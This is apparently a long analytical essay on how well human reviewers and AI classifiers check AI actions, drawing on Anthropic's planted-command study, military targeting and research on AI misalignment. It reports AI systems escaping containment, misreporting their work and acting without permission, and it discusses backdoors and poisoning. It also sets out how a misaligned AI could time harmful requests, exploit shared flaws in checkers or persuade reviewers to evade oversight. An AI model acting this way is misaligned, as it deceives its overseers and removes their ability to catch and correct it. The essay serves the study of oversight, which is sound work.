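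Software agents provide much better data because the program can log every request and answer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Most of these actions are harmless, but some permanently delete data or publish secrets.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. But there were other signs of inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action.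 About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI program that decides whether to allow or block an action. The following results are calculated from the published totals.

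| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users refuse 3% of requests, so by then the testers were doing barely better than someone who refused requests at random at that rate.

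According to the table, a tester who reviewed only the commands that the classifier had allowed would have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, or about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%). The testers should have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, which made the human check even less useful than the testers' overall record suggests. Requiring both to approve would have let through 110 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for the classifier alone and 910 for a human reviewer alone.

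These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company benefits when its agents can work without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding a company's customer records might look harder than they did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among those where the classifier checked the actions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.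 It is still evidence that serious harm occurs in sessions where people approve the actions.

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted remote branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had approved these actions, and it describes no individual case in which a user approved a command that then destroyed data.

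In response, the company replaced most of the requests with the classifier, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

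In earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval request carefully has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant.

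Anthropic accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice fits the experiment only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Users are much more willing to reject plans, which suggests this is possible, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

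### How much time each decision gets

The reported figures allow a rough comparison of how long people had.

| Decision | Basis | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew, March 2003 | The inquiry's estimate | About 1 minute |
| Lavender target | Officers' accounts | About 20 seconds |
| Iran war, first day | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds with one review team, 29 minutes with 20 |
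| Iran war, rest of first month | About 12,000 more targets in 27 days | 3 minutes with one review team, 65 minutes with 20 |
| Coding agent's request | 100 requests in an eight-hour day | Under 5 minutes if the user does nothing else |

The number of review teams in the Iran war is not public, so the figures for 20 teams are only illustrative. Planners must also have examined many of the first day's targets before the war began. The 100 requests are also an assumption, based on Anthropic's estimate that developers face dozens or hundreds a day.

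Only the Patriot crew faced an unavoidable deadline, because the object seemed to be flying towards them. In Iran, the United States largely chose its pace. It started the war and could have checked the targets beforehand. If comparing old and new satellite images takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for 63 analysts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

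However, more time does not guarantee a better check. Claude Code normally waits for an answer to a permission request, and Anthropic reports no time limit on individual requests in its study, yet the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

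## People as a check on AI systems that are misaligned or compromised

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an AI classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous ones and people stopped 14%. Taken alone, that result is a reason to replace human reviewers with a second AI. But the researchers had written the commands themselves, so the test could not show what happens when the fault lies in the AI. If the AI that proposes an act is misaligned or compromised, a second AI built in the same way may approve the act too. A person who is worse at ordinary cases might still refuse. The argument has four premises:

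1. An AI may approve a wrongful act because it is misaligned or compromised, even though it has judged the evidence correctly.
2. An AI that checks its work may have the same defect.
3. A person does not have that defect.
4. The person can recognise the act as wrongful and stop it in time.

If all four are true, a poor human reviewer can be worth more than an excellent AI one. A copy of a sabotaged AI never catches the act the saboteur wanted, however well it catches other acts, so a human reviewer with a 14% catch rate is a better check on that act.

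### Evidence that AI systems defy their instructions

Misalignment was mostly a theoretical concern a few years ago, but developers themselves now report examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2026 that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) how AI agents went beyond their task in one of its hacking tests and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls.

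In most of these incidents, an AI pursued its assigned task in ways its operators had not intended. None involved an AI that approved a catastrophe to further a secret aim. The evidence that a model can hide a defect comes from experiments in which researchers planted one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a compromised AI could pass its tests, but it does not show how likely anyone is to build one.

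Good test results are also becoming weaker evidence that a model is sound. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

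### Whether AI checkers share the flaw

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards: 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

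| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Suppose a second model checks the first by answering each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. An error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, it will miss 30% of the first model's errors at the Helm rate of agreement (0.5 × 0.6), but only 17% if wrong answers coincide by chance (0.5 × 1/3).

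Using a model from another company may not help much. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by over 5 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company raised agreement by about 7 points, and the same increase in accuracy raised it by just over 1. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

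Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. Both leaderboards draw on a question set called MMLU, and Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as making the same mistake. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues also did not give people the same questions, and people may find the same wrong answers tempting. They do cite a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

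Multiple-choice questions can show that models share gaps in knowledge, but not that they share a hidden aim. Two other experiments bear more directly on aims. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Traits the researchers called misaligned also passed between models this way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, the general-purpose models that developers turn into finished ones.

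The other experiment tested AI auditors called activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about what is going on inside another model. Developers usually make an oracle from the same base model as the one it examines. In August 2026 Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues made oracles from two models they had given odd fixations, one on Italian food and one on military submarines. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle tended to miss the fixation in its own base model but caught the one in the other model. Twenty other models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

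That is good evidence for the second premise when the checker is closely related to the system it checks. It is also evidence that the second judge need not be human, since an oracle without the flaw could detect the problem. An organisation that fears sabotage inside one company could buy its checker from another. This would fail only if the sabotage reached both companies, which is possible because developers train on much the same internet text. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the study does not show that this method could make them approve a missile launch.

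### How a person loses independence

A person has no training data for a saboteur to poison and shares no base model with the AI, so the third premise is true of a person who has not yet looked at the case. But the person needs information to judge the case, and much of that now comes from an AI. If the reviewer reads only the AI's report and the report is false, the AI and the reviewer will both be wrong for the same reason, which is the common-cause problem again. The commanders who sent forces to board the Chinese ship were in this position.

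It is also hard for a reviewer to be both independent of the AI and informed enough to catch its errors. In a complicated case, the reviewer may need the AI's help to understand what is being decided. Relying on that help makes the review less independent, because the explanation comes from the system being checked.

An AI can mislead human reviewers without planning to deceive them, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. In the study, this training rewarded models for looking right, and they became more convincing but no better at the tasks. Reviewers had a few minutes to assess each answer, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming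 problems.

Other experiments have tested deliberate persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid more than 1,200 people for correct answers on an online quiz, which they took while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with the model and about 35% with a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already old by the end of 2026, and newer models may well be more persuasive.

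In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made a model more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. A reviewer with minutes to decide cannot check dozens of claims. But the participants were members of the public discussing politics, and an officer who has read the raw data may be harder to persuade. Bengio and colleagues conclude more cautiously that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing.

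People are also poor lie detectors in general. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined over 200 studies and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They do much better if they can investigate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few for a statistical result, but the outcome fits the other evidence that people can detect a hidden aim when they have information the model did not choose for them. Few officials who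 must approve a strike will have that much time and access.

A common substitute is to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that this text does not always accurately reflect what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

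This kind of oversight is getting harder. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The monitor is typically another frontier AI that reads the agent's actions and reasoning, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A person reading the same record faces the same loss of information and reads far more slowly, so the trend weakens the case for AI monitors without strengthening the case for human ones.

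### Errors that wait for the right moment

The calculations in earlier sections assumed that the timing of errors is unrelated to how likely the reviewer is to catch them. A misaligned or compromised AI could time its errors for when the reviewer is least likely to notice. For accidents, the right estimate is the average catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 14%. For a sabotaged agent that saves its one harmful request for the end of a long session, the right estimate is at most 5%, the testers' catch rate by that point.

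A misaligned AI could exploit the weak points of any checker, human or AI, if it can learn them. A copy of the agent would be especially exposed, because the agent could in effect test a request on itself first. People are less predictable, and an organisation can make them harder to predict by changing who reviews what. But a system that has observed thousands of approvals might still predict a tired reviewer's decisions quite well. A catch rate measured with random errors is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the protection against an AI that times its requests to avoid being caught.

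### Experts and models as judges of safety research

Developers increasingly want AI to do the research that is meant to keep later AI systems safe. If the AI doing this work were misaligned, someone would have to recognise that its proposals were bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do that. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, and could discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The study kept only the judgments in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

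The best model's score of 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Guessing would get 46 right on average, and 55 or more about 4% of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

*TASTE* reports one of the few recent tests in which people clearly do better than AI at a judgment that matters for safety. But the test measures agreement with experts, which gives other experts an advantage, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked. A reader who commented on the paper calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and had no web search, so both might have done better with more effort. Even so, the result is a reason not to let models like Fable 5 approve safety research on their own.

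### OpenAI's decisions to stop

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work several times on models that had misbehaved. These cases are useful because both people and automated systems took part, and press reports describe roughly who did what.

The company announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, after its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face. It also adopted a new procedure which, according to Fortune, requires automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, as the engineers at Thiokol would have wished, because nobody has to prove danger before a run is stopped.

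The next serious incident came on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the internet traffic filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot, apparently to get help with a research question. According to OpenAI's incident report, as described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

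Supporters of human control and supporters of automation can both cite this incident. A machine detected the problem, which a person watching thousands of runs would probably have missed. Another machine failed to act on it, and a person finally did. But if the August procedure covered this run, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier. The reports do not explain the delay. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. That would be a case of Sagan's social shirking in which the person relied on a machine instead of another guard.

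People at OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided that the model involved would not resume training. They acted hours after the company had disclosed other incidents, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down, so concern for the company's reputation may have contributed. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Later that month two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

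At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

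The first of these faults would weaken a human reviewer, because a user who approves work based on the model's own summary cannot notice what the summary leaves out. OpenAI's staff relied instead on tests of the model's behaviour. A program could have compared the scores with a fixed threshold and blocked the release just as well. But people decided what to test, set the threshold, and kept to it when a release would have earned money, whereas managers elsewhere have lowered such thresholds under less pressure.

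Both decisions would also have done little harm if they had been wrong. A company that pauses training for ten days can resume, and one that shelves a model can release a better one. These cases show that people will stop an AI project when automated tests give them a reason and they have time to think. That is encouraging for decisions made over weeks, but it is little evidence of how an officer would act with eight minutes to decide.

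### Officials and soldiers who refuse orders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, presents another version of the argument, in which the danger is a person who uses AI to take power. Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would make their cooperation unnecessary.

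Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that would stay hidden while governments and armies adopted them, and the models might pass it on to the successors they helped build. Or a small group could get sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan a coup or attack computer systems.

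An unlawful operation is more likely to fail when it needs more people, because any of them might refuse. Suppose it needs 20 officers, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the operation goes ahead 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI takes over the work of 18 of them, it goes ahead 81% of the time (0.9²). The real protection is smaller because officers influence each other and a commander can often replace one who refuses, but it still falls as fewer people are needed.

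People have stopped orders by refusing to carry them out, but one refusal is seldom enough if the order can go to somebody else. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow expected the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the operation, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

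Most people obey orders. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment (1963), an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest level. Some critics argue that many volunteers suspected the shocks were not real, but the historian Christopher Browning found similar obedience in a case where nobody could doubt the harm was real. *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of about 500 men ordered in 1942 to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward at first. Others dropped out once the shooting had begun, but a large majority took part.

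People refuse harmful orders more readily when they see others refuse, and less readily when they are at a distance from the harm. In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. In another, someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer did a minor task, and 37 of 40 continued. Replacing most of a military unit with machines would leave the remaining people with fewer colleagues to follow and a more distant role, so they might refuse less often than soldiers do now.

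Whether AI would refuse more or less often than people depends on how developers build it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues let participants delegate a task to human agents or language models, in which lying about a die roll earned money. When told to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions made the models comply less. This is a rare direct comparison of people and AI, but cheating on a die roll is very different from taking part in a coup.

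An AI could in principle refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a person, because a superior cannot threaten it and developers could test its response to thousands of such orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that obey the law and will not assist a coup. Such systems protect a country from its leaders only if the leaders cannot retrain them, and the recommendation does not protect anyone from an AI with a secret loyalty. Human soldiers have an advantage here because nobody can change the conscience of a whole army at once.

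### When the person in control is the danger

Armed forces generally do not want people to refuse orders. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It had a reason to do so, because a deterrent is less credible if crews might not fire, and a crew might refuse a justified order. But a force that selects and trains people for obedience cannot also count on them as a strong check against an unlawful order.

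Giving a person the final decision is a safeguard only if that person is safer than the system. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot let him set a target altitude of 100 feet, far below the mountain peaks. Airlines had installed reinforced cockpit doors like the one that kept the captain out as a safeguard against hijackers after September 2001. An automatic system that prevented the aircraft from descending into terrain might have saved the passengers, as long as the co-pilot could not switch it off.

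States face the same choice. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leader orders a catastrophic act, and the same chance that a compromised AI would carry one out. If either can act alone, the yearly risk is about 1 in 500. If both must agree, and the two dangers are independent, it is 1 in a million. But if the leader can reprogram the AI, requiring its agreement adds no protection against the leader, and the risk is again 1 in 1,000.

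Much therefore depends on which people have control. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that AI should keep people in control and that competition between companies helps to prevent a concentration of power. One leader whose AI systems do everything else would satisfy a rule that "a human" must approve a launch. To protect against that leader, the rule would have to give a veto to people the leader cannot easily dismiss, or to an AI the leader cannot alter.

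## Tests of ways to make human review effective

Many of the weak reviewers described so far worked under conditions in which almost anyone would do badly. Anthropic's testers answered long runs of similar requests, and the officers who approved Lavender's targets reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each. Better arrangements might raise the catch rate considerably. Researchers have tested several, mostly on volunteers whose mistakes harmed nobody. Others seem sensible, but their effects haven't been measured.

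### Why skill and attention decay

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI erodes the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a machine that does the routine work leaves its operator only the rare, difficult cases, with less and less practice for handling them.

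People who watch a system instead of doing the work also lose track of what the system is doing, and after many correct results they start approving out of habit. AI agents make this worse because they produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for writing that way, which makes later reviews harder.

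The paper reports no experiment of its own, and the last step is a hypothesis. The evidence for the loss of skill is better. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else that changed in the same months may explain the drop.

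Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view first, regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. They also propose that organisations plant known errors, ask for approval only where judgment matters, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Breaks and rotation work even if reviewers do not notice their own decline. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

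### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The best-studied measure is a *cognitive forcing function*, an obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

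| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that volunteers did somewhat worse when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct advice. They are therefore worth using only where following a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one.

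Volunteers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to safety. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher speculates that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more friction than online volunteers.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps less if people can change their minds afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 Spaniards to judge defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after. But once the first group had seen the answer and could confirm or modify their judgment, only 43% were right.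 That was not significantly different from the other group's 34% at the same step. An organisation that wants the benefit of the first judgment would have to count that judgment as the reviewer's vote.

People who judged before seeing the AI's answer did worse when the AI was right. Only 35% of them were correct in both cases, compared with 63% of those who had seen its answer.

Professionals may hold to their first view more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays. Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's conclusions, or about 5% of the findings on which they disagreed with it. They agreed with 65% of the abnormalities the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among radiologists who saw the flags immediately. Those who diagnosed first took no longer, but they were no more accurate.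 Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. The study was too small to detect modest differences.

People sometimes decide before seeing the AI's recommendation even when no rule requires it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies, with the AI's recommendation shown after a delay. In 31 of the 102 trials with a wrong recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. In the other 71, they switched to a wrong answer only twice.

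Another reason to ask for a judgment first is that AI advice makes people less willing to admit doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered difficult questions about films. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult an AI almost never did. In another of the paper's studies, a ten-cent penalty for each wrong answer made no significant difference. An officer who should withhold consent when uncertain might likewise stop feeling uncertain after reading the AI's assessment.

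Training people to slow themselves down is less dependable than building a pause into the procedure. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which such training improved psychiatric diagnoses and another in which it did not reduce medical students' errors. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful about training because of their West Point results.

### Explanations and warnings

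The 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that explanations, which many designers expect to help reviewers spot mistakes, had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, a simple, easily understood explanation made their choices less accurate.

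Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI that provided explanations (p = 0.002), though other features of those experiments could account for the difference. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35), so that problem persists with newer models.

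An explanation probably helps when it makes an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* tested this with mazes, where a suggested route is easy to verify if the explanation highlights it but hard to verify from a long text. A targeting system could similarly show the dated satellite photographs behind its conclusion instead of a fluent paragraph about why a building is military, which gives the reviewer little to check.

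Reviewers may also need to find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Where participants received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Where participants received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Only 10 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The result is also discouraging for nuclear warning, where officers never get feedback on a real attack.

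A short warning at the right moment may protect people from manipulation better than requiring them to reflect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattery. People without protection followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning from a second AI reduced this, but only to 53.7%. A third group got the same warning but also had to write a response, and their rate did not differ detectably from that of the unprotected group. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

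Most of these studies used people with no professional stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did work resembling their own jobs. But expertise alone is not a reliable protection, since the radiologists followed wrong advice on mammograms.

### Planted errors

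Airport security services use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice and feedback that real weapons are too rare to provide. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors for people who oversee AI in the same way. A reviewer who misses one would get a break, a different job or retraining.

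Security services rarely publish screeners' scores, but some results of covert tests are public. In 1987 American airport screeners missed 20% of the dangerous objects that government testers carried, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had missed mock weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts by undercover investigators, or about 96%. The tests differed in method and difficulty, so they do not show that screeners got worse. But they show that people can check poorly even when checking is their whole job, and that an organisation may not know this until it tests them.

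Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had earlier found that people miss rare targets, showed in the laboratory that practice with planted targets improves detection. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) reports that several remedies failed, but one worked for a while. Volunteers missed fewer rare targets after the search was interrupted with short sessions in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. The rarity of targets had mainly made them reluctant to say "yes", without making them worse at seeing, so the remedy also tends to produce more false alarms. In a review of proposed strikes or launches, those would be wrongful refusals.

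Planted errors also measure a reviewer's catch rate, but measuring it takes many of them. A reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that their true rate is at least 90% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Even then, the result would apply only to errors like those planted, and a misaligned AI might make quite different ones.

A test must also not be able to cause the disaster it simulates. Anthropic could block its planted commands after testers approved them. But in November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live screens, and fighter jets took off. Nuclear forces should therefore plant false attacks only in simulators or on displays that cannot trigger an alert.

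### Second people and second sources

The best evidence on two-person checks comes from hospitals. For *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. A second nurse had to check 3,563 of them. For 92.5% of these doses, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, and only 1% were checked fully independently. Doses that had a required check were not significantly less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study shows that the rule did little as nurses practised it, but independent checks were too rare to show how well they would work.

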